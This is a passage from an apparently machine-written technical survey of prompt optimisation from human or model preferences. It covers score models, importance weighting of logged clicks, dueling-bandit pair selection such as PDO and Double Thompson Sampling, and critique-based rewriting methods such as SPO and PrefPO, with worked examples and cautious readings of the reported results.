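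The formula resembles APOHF's loss, but it uses the score of one prompt, whereas APOHF uses the difference between two. It is trained on correctness rather than preference, so labelling the records requires the right answers, although using the system does not. The score model was XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees and predicted better than a neural network.

When a new question arrives, the score model rates $n$ candidate prompts, and the target model answers using only the highest-rated one. Alternatively, the target model could answer under every prompt and then check its own answers. With 110 candidates and GPT-3.5 as the target model, this alternative cost about 10 cents per question, while Prompt-OIRL cost less than a tenth of a cent.

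Sun and colleagues tested three target models on three arithmetic datasets. When they had records for several prompts, choosing a prompt for each question did 8.8% better than using the single best prompt for every question. Adding new candidates improved the result by only 1.8%, so most of this gain came from choosing well among the prompts in the records. When they had records for only one prompt, the gain over that prompt was 24.3%, but some of it may come from having other prompts available.

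A support desk could use the same design with a label such as whether the customer wrote again within a week. The score model might then learn that draft A suits messages about refunds and draft B the rest, a difference that no single system prompt can fully exploit.

### Fitting an evaluator to one round of ratings

APOHF needs a verdict from the user in every round, whereas *PLHF* (Yang, Zheng and Lin, 2025) collects all the human feedback at the start. Experts rate a set of existing outputs, and a language model learns to imitate their ratings. This model then grades the outputs of every new prompt during the search. The experts give numeric scores or verdicts on single outputs, so the method does not use comparisons.

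The evaluator is an ordinary language model with a carefully chosen prompt, and its weights don't change. A standard prompt optimiser can tune that prompt because the evaluator's grades can be checked against the experts' ratings. The researchers used DSPy, which searches for useful worked examples to put in a prompt, and TextGrad, which revises a prompt using a model's written feedback. They then ran the same optimiser on the task prompt, using the evaluator's grades to measure success.

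The most realistic test used a commercial assistant that writes database queries to answer questions about bank records. Company experts labelled 10 good and 20 bad examples. On the test questions, the experts judged GPT-3.5 correct 74% of the time with its original prompt and 88% with the prompt tuned using the fitted evaluator. Accuracy was 78% when DSPy instead used GPT-4o as an untuned judge, and 82% when it used a measure of similarity to reference answers. The test had 100 questions, so the improvement over the original prompt is probably real, but the lead over the similarity measure is only slightly more than one standard error.

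DSPy raised the evaluator's accuracy from 0.53 to 0.80, but this is weaker evidence for the evaluator than it looks. All the accuracies in this comparison match whole numbers out of 30, so they probably come from the 30 labelled examples. An evaluator that rejected everything would score 0.67 on those examples.

The original raters were unavailable for three public datasets, one of dialogues and two of school essays, so Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o as a substitute, after tuning its prompt with DSPy. By GPT-4o's ratings, their method improved outputs by 2.6% to 8.7%. GPT-4o may make the same mistakes as the evaluator, because the same kind of procedure produced both.

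### Learning from logged clicks

Clicks and other signals from ordinary use can also guide the choice of prompt. Suppose each of the shop's replies has a button marked "this solved my problem". The shop logs the message, the draft prompt that produced the reply and whether the customer clicked. Each customer saw only one draft's reply, so the shop can't simply compare click rates if it used the drafts on different kinds of message.

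Suppose the log covers 500 simple messages and 500 hard ones, and the shop used draft B mainly on the hard ones.

| | Clicks with draft A | Clicks with draft B |
|---|---|---|
| Simple messages | 200 of 400 (50%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Hard messages | 20 of 100 (20%) | 120 of 400 (30%) |
| All messages | 220 of 500 (44%) | 180 of 500 (36%) |

Draft B does better on both kinds of message but worse overall. *Importance weighting* corrects this by counting each record in proportion to how much likelier the new rule is to choose that prompt than the old rule was. Let $\pi_0(p\mid x)$ be the probability that the old rule chose prompt $p$ for message $x$, and $\pi(p\mid x)$ the probability under the new rule. With $r_i=1$ for a click and 0 for no click, the estimated click rate of the new rule over $n$ records is

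$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(p_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(p_i\mid x_i)}\,r_i .$$

To estimate the effect of always using draft B, the shop ignores the records from draft A. The old rule used draft B on only a fifth of simple messages, so the shop counts each click on those messages five times. It counts each click on a hard message 1.25 times. The estimate is $(60\times5+120\times1.25)/1000=45\%$. The same calculation for draft A gives 35%.

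Weighting works badly with many prompts. If the old rule chose evenly among 1,000 prompts, a log of 50,000 records contains about 50 for each prompt. To estimate the result of always using one prompt, each of its records gets a weight of 1,000, so a few chance clicks can determine which prompt seems best. Weighting also can't evaluate a prompt that the old rule never used. The alternative is to train a score model on the log and use its predictions, but these may be wrong for prompts that the old rule rarely chose.

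Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data*, reduce the problem by comparing replies instead of prompts. Different prompts often lead to similar replies, and the customer sees only the reply. Their method, Direct Sentence Off-policy gradient (DSO), replaces the ratio for the exact prompt with a ratio for replies similar to the one in the log. A click therefore counts as evidence for every prompt likely to produce a similar reply. The bandwidth sets how similar two replies must be. A wide bandwidth makes the estimate steadier but can group together replies that customers would judge differently.

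In a synthetic test with 1,000 options, DSO learned more from 500 records than the other methods did from 8,000. Kiyohara and colleagues then tested it on film descriptions tailored to individual users. Mistral-7B wrote the descriptions, the 1,000 prompts were keywords related to film, genre and culture, and the log contained 50,000 records. They report that DSO's average gain over using no prompt was five times that of the other methods, which doesn't mean it got five times as many clicks. A model that the researchers had trained on film ratings simulated the clicks.

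Real feedback can also arrive late or not at all. *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) keeps APOHF's way of choosing a favourite and a challenger but lets each verdict arrive after a random delay. If a verdict misses a deadline, the method counts it as a loss for the favourite and gives extra weight to the wins that arrive in time. Suppose 80% of verdicts arrive in time and the favourite wins 75% of comparisons. Counting missing verdicts as losses would lower its measured win rate to 60%, and weighting each recorded win by $1/0.8$ restores it to 75%.

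Dropping the missing verdicts would also give 75%, provided the chance of an answer doesn't depend on the verdict. In a shop it may well depend on the verdict, since annoyed customers might answer more often. The correction doesn't fix this, because it assumes every comparison has the same known probability of being answered.

### Where score models fail

A score model is least reliable on prompts unlike those it learned from. Sun and colleagues measured how often their model correctly predicted whether a prompt would lead to the right answer on questions new to the model. These are the results after training on records for five prompts.

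| Target model and dataset | Prompts seen in training | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, MAWPS | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| GPT-3.5, SVAMP | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, MAWPS | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, SVAMP | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| TigerBot-13B, MAWPS | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| TigerBot-13B, SVAMP | 0.74 | 0.71 |

Some of the fall may come from the new prompts succeeding more or less often than the old ones. But the right-hand column is the relevant one for prompt search, which looks for prompts that nobody has tried. Picking the prompt with the highest of many predicted scores makes the problem worse, since it favours prompts that the model happens to overrate, and this can lead to overoptimisation. On GSM8K, a harder set of arithmetic problems, the score model was no better than GPT-3.5 checking its own answers, even for prompts seen in training.

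Unfamiliar inputs also make predictions less accurate. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) describes a small model that predicts how often a language model will solve a given problem. Its predictions were useful on most unseen tests but became less accurate as the subject moved further from the training problems.

More varied training data may help. In *Knowing How to Edit*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran 11,530 prompts in many styles ten times each and trained a score model on how often each prompt worked. The model predicted from the text alone whether a prompt would succeed more than half the time, and it was right in 83.7% of cases. An optimiser that used its predictions beat earlier methods on eight benchmarks with three target models. However, the training data took over 115,000 runs of a language model and relied on known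 correct answers, so a team with only a few hundred human judgements couldn't use the same method.

Fitting a score to very few labels can be worse than not fitting one. Yang and colleagues varied the number of rated examples from 0 to 100 on two of their datasets. The evaluator's errors grew with the first few examples and fell well below the starting level only with more. The quality of the final outputs likewise dropped before it rose.

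Having few labels also makes it hard to tell whether a prompt is good enough. *Predicting Performance of Symbolic and Prompt Programs with Examples* (Zheng, Hu et al., 2026) compared prompts with ordinary computer programs. Programs tended to pass either all their tests or none, so a few passes were good evidence that a program was correct. Passing the same few tests was much weaker evidence for prompts, because many were only nearly correct. A prompt that works 80% of the time will pass five tests in a row about a third of the time.

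A score model can go out of date without any visible sign when the target model changes. Sun and colleagues point out that their records depend on the target model, because a prompt that helps one model may not help another. The same applies to APOHF, whose network learns how well a prompt works with one particular model. If the provider replaces the target model with a new version, the shop's score model will keep returning the old predictions.

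An evaluator that reads outputs, like the one in PLHF, is less exposed to this. A clear and correct reply is still good if a different model wrote it, so the evaluator can remain useful as long as the new replies resemble those the experts rated. However, the shop must run the target model before it can score anything. With either kind of score model, the shop can collect about 100 fresh comparisons after the change and check how often the score model predicts the winner. If that rate has fallen close to one half, the shop needs to retrain the score model on new verdicts.

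## Choosing which prompts to compare

A shop with 20 draft prompts has 190 pairs to compare. If the better draft in each pair wins 60% of the time, about 100 comparisons per pair are enough to identify it, or about 19,000 in total. $K$ drafts form $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so doubling the number of drafts roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

Most of that effort would go into ranking bad drafts, while the shop only wants to find the best draft. It can get by with fewer verdicts if it decides after each comparison which pair to judge next. APOHF chooses pairs using predicted scores and a bonus for uncertainty, which requires an embedding for every prompt. Other methods need only a record of which prompt beat which.

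### The dueling bandit problem

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). The learner has to divide its trials between options that have done well and options it knows little about. In a *dueling bandit* problem, each trial compares two options and reveals only which one won.

*Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) describes the standard setting. There are $K$ fixed options, and option $i$ beats option $j$ with a fixed probability $q_{i,j}$ that the learner doesn't know. Each result is independent of the earlier ones. For the shop, $q_{i,j}$ is the win rate it would find if it could compare drafts $i$ and $j$ on unlimited messages.

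The learner can have either of two goals. One is to keep *regret* low, which means comparing good options as often as possible. If $*$ is the best option and the learner compares $i_t$ with $j_t$ in trial $t$, a common definition of regret after $T$ trials is

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\big(q_{*,i_t}-\tfrac12\big)+\big(q_{*,j_t}-\tfrac12\big)}{2}.$$

If the best draft would beat the two compared drafts 60% and 70% of the time, the comparison adds 0.15 to regret. Minimising regret suits a shop that runs its comparisons on live customers, who are worse off when both replies are bad.

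The other goal is to identify the best option in as few comparisons as possible. Every comparison then counts equally, however bad the options are. A shop that tests its drafts on stored messages has this second goal, but much of the theory concerns the first. The two can conflict, because a learner reaches zero regret only by comparing the best option with itself, and that comparison provides no new information.

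### Which prompt counts as the best

The obvious candidate is a prompt that beats every other prompt more than half the time, known as a *Condorcet winner*. There may not be one. Suppose the shop's messages divide equally into three types, and the judge ranks the replies from three drafts like this:

| Type of message | Best reply | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | A | B | C |
| Late deliveries | B | C | A |
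| Broken items | C | A | B |

Draft A beats B on refunds and broken items. B beats C on refunds and late deliveries, and C beats A on late deliveries and broken items. Each draft therefore beats one rival on two-thirds of messages and loses to the other on two-thirds. The judge is consistent on every message, and the cycle appears only when the shop adds up results across types.

No set of utility scores, one per draft, can represent these results. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A beats B more than half the time only if $u_A>u_B$. The other two results require $u_B>u_C$ and $u_C>u_A$, and together the three inequalities would make $u_A$ greater than itself. Fitting the model to equal numbers of comparisons from each pair gives all three drafts the same utility. The fitted model predicts an even split for every pair, but the true split is two to one.

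When there is no Condorcet winner, a common fallback is the *Copeland winner*, the prompt that beats the largest number of others:

$$C(i)=\big|\{\,j\neq i : q_{i,j}>\tfrac12\,\}\big|.$$

In the example, each draft has a Copeland score of 1, so all three tie. Their average win rates are also equal, at 50%. The shop would have to look at margins, which a count of wins leaves out, or use a different draft for each type of message.

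Real data can also lack a Condorcet winner. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) gives the example of MSLR-WEB10k, a Microsoft dataset for ranking search results.

Another weakness of the Copeland rule is that it ignores how large each win is. Wu and Liu (2016), in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, describe an extreme case. Suppose there are five prompts, and the first beats each of the others 50.1% of the time. The second narrowly loses to the first but always beats the other three. The first is the Copeland winner with an average win rate of 50.1%, while the second averages 87%. The shop would probably prefer the second prompt, and would need about a million comparisons to confirm that the first beats it at all.

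The *Borda winner* is the prompt with the highest average win rate. At least one always exists, and according to *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits*, it is more robust to errors in the estimated win rates. It looks like the safer target when choosing a prompt from a few hundred noisy verdicts.

### How PDO chooses a pair

PDO, the optimiser built by Wu and colleagues, looks for the Copeland winner and uses the average win rate only to break ties. It chooses pairs of prompts with Double Thompson Sampling, which Wu and Liu introduced.

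In Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, the learner draws a random value for each unknown quantity from the range that the evidence leaves plausible, then acts as if those values were true. An option that has done poorly over a few trials sometimes gets a high draw, so the learner tries it again, but this almost never happens once the option has done poorly over many trials.

In PDO the unknown quantities are the win rates. Let $W_{ij}$ be the number of times prompt $i$ has beaten prompt $j$. The belief about the true win rate is a Beta distribution, a standard curve for an unknown probability:

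$$\theta_{ij}\sim\mathrm{Beta}(W_{ij}+1,\;W_{ji}+1).$$

Before any comparison, every win rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. After 7 wins in 10, most of the distribution lies between 0.4 and 0.9. After 70 wins in 100, most of it lies between about 0.6 and 0.8.

PDO then repeats five steps.

1. Remove prompts that are very unlikely to be the Copeland winner. For each prompt, count the opponents it could still plausibly beat, using an upper confidence bound on each win rate, and keep the prompts with the highest count.
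2. Draw a win rate for every pair. The first prompt is the one that beats the most opponents according to these draws.
3. Draw new win rates for the possible opponents against the first prompt. The second prompt is the one with the highest draw. Wu and Liu exclude any opponent that has already clearly beaten the first prompt, because another comparison would add little information. An opponent is eligible only if the lower confidence bound on its chance of beating the first prompt is at most one half.
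4. Run the target model under both prompts and have the judge compare the outputs.
5. Add the result to the win counts.

The upper and lower bounds after $t$ steps are

$$\frac{W_{ij}}{N_{ij}}\pm\sqrt{\frac{\alpha\log t}{N_{ij}}},$$

where $N_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons between the two prompts and $\alpha$ sets the width. PDO uses $\alpha=1.2$. Wu and Liu's algorithm may also pair a prompt with itself, as low regret eventually requires, but PDO doesn't allow this.

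### One round with numbers

Suppose the shop has three new drafts, D, E and F, and has made 20 comparisons.

| Pair | Record | Belief about the first draft's win rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| D against E | 7 wins, 3 losses | Beta(8, 4) | 0.67 |
| D against F | 3 wins, 2 losses | Beta(4, 3) | 0.57 |
| E against F | 2 wins, 3 losses | Beta(3, 4) | 0.43 |

The first step removes no drafts. Draft E has beaten D in only 30% of their comparisons, but with $t=21$ the upper bound on its win rate is $0.30+0.60=0.90$. At this stage a draft would have to lose 15 comparisons in a row to the same rival before its bound fell below one half. Wu and Liu found that this step seldom removes an option in practice, so the random draws mostly determine which drafts are compared.

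Suppose the first draws are 0.62 for D against E, 0.44 for D against F and 0.35 for E against F. F beats both rivals and D beats only E, so F becomes the first prompt even though D has the better record. Under the beliefs in the table, F beats both rivals in about 23% of draws, D in 58% and E in 4%. The remaining draws contain a cycle, and the algorithm then chooses at random.

The second draws concern only F's opponents. Suppose the draws give D a 0.66 chance of beating F and E a 0.48 chance. D is the stronger challenger, so the judge compares D with F, and D wins. D's record against F is now 4 wins and 2 losses, and the belief becomes Beta(5, 3). The chance that the next draw puts F ahead of D falls from 34% to 23%.

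The search saved verdicts in this round by comparing draft E only a few times. As evidence against E accumulates, the search uses fewer verdicts to find out exactly how bad E is.

PDO also changes the pool of prompts. In the main experiments, after rounds 10 and 20, it removed the ten prompts with the lowest Copeland scores and had a language model write ten new variants of the three with the highest. The variants might have a different tone or wording, or include made-up worked examples. They start without a record, so each has an even chance of beating any rival in the next draw and soon gets tested.

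PDO estimates each pair's win rate separately, so results from the other two pairs don't affect its estimate for D against F. With 20 prompts, it has 190 win rates to estimate. *Duel-Evolve* (2026), which uses a model's own comparisons to search for better answers to a query, instead assumes that each candidate has one hidden utility. 20 candidates then have only 20 unknowns, and each comparison provides evidence about many pairs. Unlike PDO's separate estimates, however, these utilities can't represent a cycle.

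### How well PDO performed

Wu and colleagues tested PDO on 16 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench Hard. They compared it with no added prompt, two standard hand-written prompts, and Xiang's method, which keeps one current best prompt and looks for a better one. None of these methods used correct answers to choose a prompt. PDO had the highest average accuracy on 13 of the 16 tasks.

PDO's largest gains were on individual reasoning tasks. On Web of Lies, which asks who is lying, it reached 94.2%, against 86.1% for the runner-up, a hand-written prompt telling the model to make a plan and then follow it. On tracking seven objects, PDO scored 64.1% against 54.3%. On at least six of the other tasks it won, its lead was less than 1.5 percentage points, smaller than the variation between runs. On two of the three tasks it lost, the model did better with no added prompt than with the one PDO chose.

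PDO also made more judge calls than Xiang's method, with 750 (30 rounds of 25 comparisons) against 60 in the default setting of Xiang's method (20 rounds with three votes each). Some of PDO's advantage may come from the extra judging. However, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the shapes task, PDO found better prompts than Xiang's method at every judging budget the team tried.

A fairer test of the selection rule changes only how the search picks pairs. Wu and colleagues ran this test on MS MARCO, where a model scores the final answers from 1 to 5. Self-Sparring is another method based on random draws, and RUCB chooses pairs using confidence bounds.

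| Rule for choosing pairs | Rounds | Description | Entity | Numeric | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double Thompson Sampling | 5 | 4.52 | 4.38 | 4.00 | 4.32 |
| Double Thompson Sampling | 15 | 4.61 | 4.48 | 4.11 | 4.45 |
| Self-Sparring | 15 | 4.59 | 4.50 | 4.11 | 4.43 |
| RUCB | 15 | 4.55 | 4.40 | 4.03 | 4.39 |
| Random pairs | 15 | 4.48 | 4.44 | 4.00 | 4.33 |

The gaps between methods are small. After 15 rounds, Double Thompson Sampling leads random pairs by 0.04 to 0.13 points and differs from Self-Sparring by at most 0.02. On questions about entities, random pairs do better than RUCB. These averages have no error bars, so the order of the closest methods could easily change in another experiment.

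The reduction in verdicts is more impressive than the difference in scores. After 5 rounds, Double Thompson Sampling had found prompts about as good as those found by comparing random pairs for 15 rounds. If each verdict requires money or an employee's time, cutting the number to a third is worthwhile even if the final prompt is only slightly better.

Wu and colleagues suggest that the methods rank in this order because many pairs of prompts are too close to separate with few verdicts and a noisy judge. Methods based on confidence bounds may use much of their budget trying to settle these near-ties, while random draws keep several strong prompts under consideration. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

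A comparison of two versions of PDO tested the effect of writing new prompts. One version replaced the ten weakest prompts with variants of the leading prompt after rounds 10 and 20, and the other kept its original 20 prompts throughout. Replacement gave a statistically significant gain on 8 of the 16 tasks. The largest gains were about six percentage points, on Web of Lies, shapes and tracking seven objects. Four tasks scored lower with replacement, by less than one point each, which is probably noise.

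If replacement did nothing, about one of the 16 separate tests would still look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. After a strict correction for this, only the gains on Web of Lies and shapes remain significant, and the result on tracking seven objects narrowly misses the threshold. New prompts clearly help on some tasks, but the evidence for a general benefit is weaker than the count of eight suggests.

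In *Automatic Prompt Engineering for Scalable Prompt Inversion in Text-to-Image Ad Generation*, Ding, Zeng and colleagues apply a dueling-bandit optimiser to prompts for advertising images. A language model compares pairs of generated images and explains its choices.

### What the regret guarantee covers

Wu and Liu prove that the regret of Double Thompson Sampling grows no faster than $K^2\log T$. They measure regret by how far the Copeland scores of the two compared options fall short of the best score. Because $\log T$ grows more slowly than $T$, the average regret per comparison approaches zero, so the algorithm eventually uses nearly all its comparisons on Copeland winners. If a Condorcet winner exists and certain ties are absent, the bound improves to $K\log T+K^2\log\log T$.

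This is a statement about the long run. For a pair in which one prompt wins 60% of the time, the bound includes a term of

$$\frac{4\alpha\log T}{(0.6-0.5)^2}.$$

With $\alpha=1.2$ and 750 comparisons, this term is about 3,200. Each comparison adds at most 1 to the regret, so the regret can't exceed 750 and the bound is uninformative for the shop at this budget. Wu and Liu say their bounds are probably loose, and they ran their own experiments for up to a million comparisons. The evidence for using the algorithm in a short prompt search therefore comes from experiments like the one on MS MARCO.

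The guarantee also assumes a fixed set of options, but PDO replaces half its pool twice. Each new prompt adds unknown win rates, and the proof doesn't show that the pool contains a good prompt or that rewriting the leader will produce one. Wu and colleagues argue informally for rewriting the leader, assuming that small edits change a prompt's quality only gradually. If so, the best place to look for a better prompt is near a good one. But Singhal and colleagues cite several studies in which small changes to a prompt caused large changes in performance, so the assumption probably fails in some cases.

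The guarantee also does not protect against a biased judge. The probabilities $q_{i,j}$ describe the judge's choices, whatever their cause, so a better search only finds the judge's preferred prompt sooner.

### Choosing pairs by Elo rating

PrefPO, the method from Singhal and colleagues, normally picks two prompts at random, has a judge compare their outputs and rewrites the loser. The team also tried picking the two prompts with the highest Elo ratings. Every prompt starts at 1500. A prompt with rating $R_i$ facing one with rating $R_j$ has an expected score of

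$$E_i=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_j-R_i)/400}},$$

and its rating changes by $32(1-E_i)$ after a win and by $-32E_i$ after a loss.

The ratings didn't help on IFEval-Hard, the set of writing requests with checkable rules. The random version found a prompt that passed all 20 test runs for 82.4% of requests, and the Elo version did so for 81.1%. Each figure has a margin of error of about six points, so a modest difference in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

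Singhal and colleagues suggest that ratings based on single verdicts carry too little information to rank the prompts, so the choice is close to random. The arithmetic suggests a harsher effect, in which a prompt that loses its first comparison never gets another, even if the judge made a mistake. When two new prompts are compared, the winner rises to 1516 and the loser falls to 1484. The loser's rewrite then enters the pool at 1500, so the next comparison is between the winner and the rewrite. After every comparison, the latest winner and the newest prompt are both rated at least 1500, so the original loser is not chosen again.

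Double Thompson Sampling penalises a loss less severely. After a single loss, a prompt still has a one-in-four chance of coming out ahead of the same rival in the next draw. In PrefPO, the harsher penalty may have mattered little because the rewrite of a losing prompt keeps part of the original. Each search also lasted only 15 comparisons, and both versions reached 90% of their final result within the first five, so a better rule for choosing pairs had little room to improve the outcome.

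## Writing new prompts from comparisons and critiques

A search over a fixed pool can only return a prompt that is already in it. In their image experiments, Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by placing the ideal prompt in every pool, but the shop can't be sure its pool contains one. Suppose a good support prompt has to tell the assistant to ask for a photo of damaged goods, and a language model includes that instruction in 1% of the drafts it writes from a description of the task. A pool of 20 drafts then has an 18% chance of containing the instruction. If a good prompt needs two such instructions, and they appear independently, the chance that at least one of the 20 drafts has both is 0.2%.

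A search that writes new prompts as it runs can add one instruction after one comparison and another after a later one. PDO does this in part by producing variants of its leading prompts, but the model that writes them isn't told why those prompts won. Other methods show the *optimiser model*, the language model that writes new prompts, what was wrong with earlier outputs.

### From a lost comparison to an edit

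PrefPO, the method from Singhal and colleagues, rewrites the losing prompt in each comparison. Suppose the shop starts it with its two original drafts. Draft A asks for a brief reply with a link to the returns policy, and draft B asks for a reply that restates the problem and then lists the steps to fix it.

1. The target model answers the message about the cracked lamp once under each draft. A model judge reads the two replies and the shop's description of a good reply. It prefers draft B's reply, and its critique is that the other reply only gave a link and left the customer not knowing what to do. The optimiser model receives draft A and the critique, with instructions to address the feedback and keep the core task the same. It writes draft A2: "Reply in under 80 words. Say what the customer should do first, then link to the returns policy."
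2. The search picks two of the three drafts at random, in this case A2 and B, and runs them on a message about a missing table leg. The judge now prefers A2's reply, because B's reply spent a paragraph restating the complaint. The optimiser model rewrites draft B as B2: "Acknowledge the problem in one sentence, then list the steps that will fix it."

The pool now contains A, B, A2 and B2. Each rewrite has picked up something from the draft that beat it, but either may not be an improvement. For example, an assistant told to say what the customer should do first may start telling people to send goods back when the shop would rather replace them. This will only come to light if a later comparison includes such a message and the judge notices the mistake.

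In PrefPO, the optimiser model sees the judge's whole conversation, so it can reread both replies as well as the critique. If the user supplies only one prompt, GPT-4.1 first writes a variant to compete with it. Singhal and colleagues chose a model stronger than the target model so that the variant would probably win. If it does, the search rewrites the user's prompt first, which keeps more of the pool close to the original wording.

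### Three ways to run the loop

Xiang's method, Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization (SPO), and Feedback Descent, from Lee's team, both rewrite the winner instead.

| | SPO | Feedback Descent | PrefPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the search keeps | The current best prompt and its outputs | The current best prompt and every critique so far | Every prompt |
| Which prompt it rewrites | The current best | The current best | The loser of the latest comparison |
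| What the optimiser model reads | The prompt, its outputs and the task's requirements | The prompt and all the critiques | The prompt, the latest critique and the judge's conversation |
| What happens if the new prompt loses | The search discards it | The search discards it but keeps the critique | It stays in the pool, and the optimiser model writes a revised version |

In SPO, the judge gives a verdict but no critique. The optimiser model reads the current best prompt's answers to three sample questions, describes their drawbacks, states its planned change in one sentence and writes a new prompt. The judge then decides whether to keep the new prompt. A round takes only eight model calls, according to Xiang and colleagues.

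Feedback Descent is designed to learn from failed attempts. Suppose draft B is the shop's current best, and a new draft C loses because its replies apologise three times. The search drops draft C, but the complaint about apologies stays in the history that the optimiser model reads in every later round.

PrefPO rewrites the loser because critiques mostly describe what was wrong with the losing output. This may be inefficient when the loser is much worse, since the rewrite may only match a prompt the search already has. But PrefPO keeps every prompt, which protects the search from wrong verdicts. SPO keeps only one, so a wrong verdict replaces the best prompt with a worse one. If eight of SPO's ten new prompts are worse than the current best, and the judge judges each one correctly 80% of the time, the chance that at least one of the eight wins by mistake is 83%.

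Xiang and colleagues argue that errors from the judge's biases don't affect the overall trend, because a verdict is only a reference for the next round and the optimiser model's understanding of the task guides the search. This seems too optimistic, since the verdict also decides which prompt survives, although a later rewrite can make up for a wrong choice. PrefPO has a separate difficulty at the end, when it has to pick one prompt from a pool of about 17.

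A critique of a few outputs can also lead to an edit that suits only those examples. *APEER* (Jin, Peng and colleagues, 2025) adds a second step to counter this. The task is reranking, in which a language model sorts search results by relevance. The optimiser model first revises a prompt using critiques of the rankings it produces on a small batch of queries. It then revises the result using pairs of earlier prompts, one that scored well on a validation set and one that scored badly. The second revision can therefore draw on differences between good and bad prompts from the whole search.

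On a 2019 set of test queries, GPT-4 got a ranking score of 76.2 out of 100 with the method, compared with 74.9 with a good hand-written prompt and 75.2 with that prompt plus "Let's think step by step". The good and bad labels came from known relevance judgements, so this doesn't show whether a model judge's verdicts would sort the prompts well enough.

### How SPO performed

SPO performed about as well on five benchmarks as methods that use correct answers. Xiang and colleagues also tested different models on a task that involves judging whether a series of movements leads back to the starting point. Using a more capable model to write the prompts did not reliably improve accuracy. With GPT-4o-mini as the target model, accuracy was 97.8% when GPT-4o-mini also wrote the prompts, 97.2% when Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote them and 96.3% when GPT-4o wrote them.

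The weaker Claude 3 Haiku had more room to improve. Its accuracy rose from 62.2% with no added prompt to between 73.0% and 89.7%, depending on the optimiser model. But a second table lists 82.0% for what appears to be the same configuration that reached 89.7%, so differences of several points between optimiser models may be noise.

Results improved at first as the number of sample questions grew, then levelled off or declined. Xiang and colleagues settled on three questions. They suggest that with too few, the prompt fits those questions too closely, and that too many give the judge more text than it can assess well.

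They also tested SPO on writing, role-play and humanities requests, which have no single right answer. A search that doesn't need right answers is most useful for tasks like these. GPT-4o preferred the outputs from optimised prompts for all three target models, and GPT-4o-mini with an optimised prompt often beat larger models without one. But GPT-4o-mini had guided the search, and GPT-4o may share some of its preferences, so human judges need to confirm the result.

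### How PrefPO performed

Singhal and colleagues ran PrefPO ten times on each of nine tasks from BIG-bench Hard, with GPT-4o as the target model and GPT-5 as both judge and optimiser. In the version with labels, the judge received the correct answers to 50 training questions along with the target model's answers. MIPROv2 searches for a combination of instructions and worked examples, while GEPA and TextGrad have a language model reflect on outputs and revise the prompt.

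| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without worked examples | 0.713 |
| Hand-written prompt with three worked examples | 0.829 |
| PrefPO without labels | 0.839 |
| TextGrad | 0.850 |
| GEPA | 0.870 |
| MIPROv2 | 0.873 |
| PrefPO with labels | 0.875 |

The top three averages are too close to rank. PrefPO with labels beat the other optimisers, not counting its label-free version, on four of the nine tasks, but the leading methods usually scored within one standard deviation of each other.

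Removing the labels lowered PrefPO's accuracy on only three tasks, by 0.09 on recommending films, 0.11 on identifying shapes and 0.14 on interpreting ambiguous pronouns. Accuracy on the other six stayed about the same. Even without those labels, the procedure seems to have used labelled validation questions to choose the final prompt. A user with no right answers might therefore score somewhat below 0.839, which is only slightly better than the hand-written prompt with worked examples.

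A separate test on the pronoun task measured how often a rewrite scored higher than the prompt it came from.

| What the judge saw | Rewrites that improved the prompt | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 examples with right answers | 57% | +0.005 |
| 50 examples with right answers | 89% | +0.107 |
| 5 examples without right answers | 41% | −0.031 |
| 50 examples without right answers | 40% | −0.054 |

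Without the correct answers, the judge chose between prompts on this task with about the same accuracy as chance, so many of its critiques probably described faults that weren't there. The optimiser model followed these critiques and made the prompts worse on average. On IFEval-Hard, where the judge could check the requirements itself without labels, 84% of rewrites improved the prompt, and the average gain was 0.136.

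IFEval-Hard consists of 148 writing requests that GPT-4o failed at least once in 20 attempts. PrefPO improves each request separately, and a request counts as solved if the target model passes all its checks 20 times in a row. PrefPO solved 82.4% and TextGrad 84.5%, a difference of three requests. PrefPO solved 75.7% when Singhal and colleagues told the optimiser model to make only minimal changes.

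Both methods may look better than they are because of how the final prompt was chosen. The procedure runs each candidate 20 times and takes the first one that passes every run. A prompt that works 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of passing 20 times in a row, but among 16 such prompts at least one almost certainly would. If the reported score comes from the same 20 runs, it overstates how reliable the chosen prompts are. Scoring them on new runs would remove this bias.

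Singhal and colleagues also tested whether a better judge or a better optimiser helps more on IFEval-Hard. With GPT-4o in both roles, PrefPO solved 68.2% of requests. Replacing only the judge with GPT-5 raised this by 6.1 percentage points, and replacing only the optimiser raised it by 11.5. Replacing both raised it to 83.8%.

They recommend upgrading the optimiser model first. That is reasonable for similar tasks, although the results of the two upgrades differ by only eight requests and each percentage has a margin of error of about six or seven points. The advice probably doesn't apply to tasks like the pronoun questions, where the judge is close to guessing, because a better optimiser can't do much with a critique of the wrong output.

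### How Feedback Descent performed

Lee and colleagues compared Feedback Descent with GEPA on four tasks, using two target models. They took GEPA's scores from the GEPA paper and gave Feedback Descent a matching budget of runs.

| Task | Feedback Descent, Qwen3-8B | GEPA, Qwen3-8B | Feedback Descent, GPT-4.1 mini | GEPA, GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: questions that need several facts | 60.00 | 62.33 | 68.33 | 69.00 |
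| IFBench: following precise instructions | 38.78 | 38.61 | 54.59 | 52.72 |
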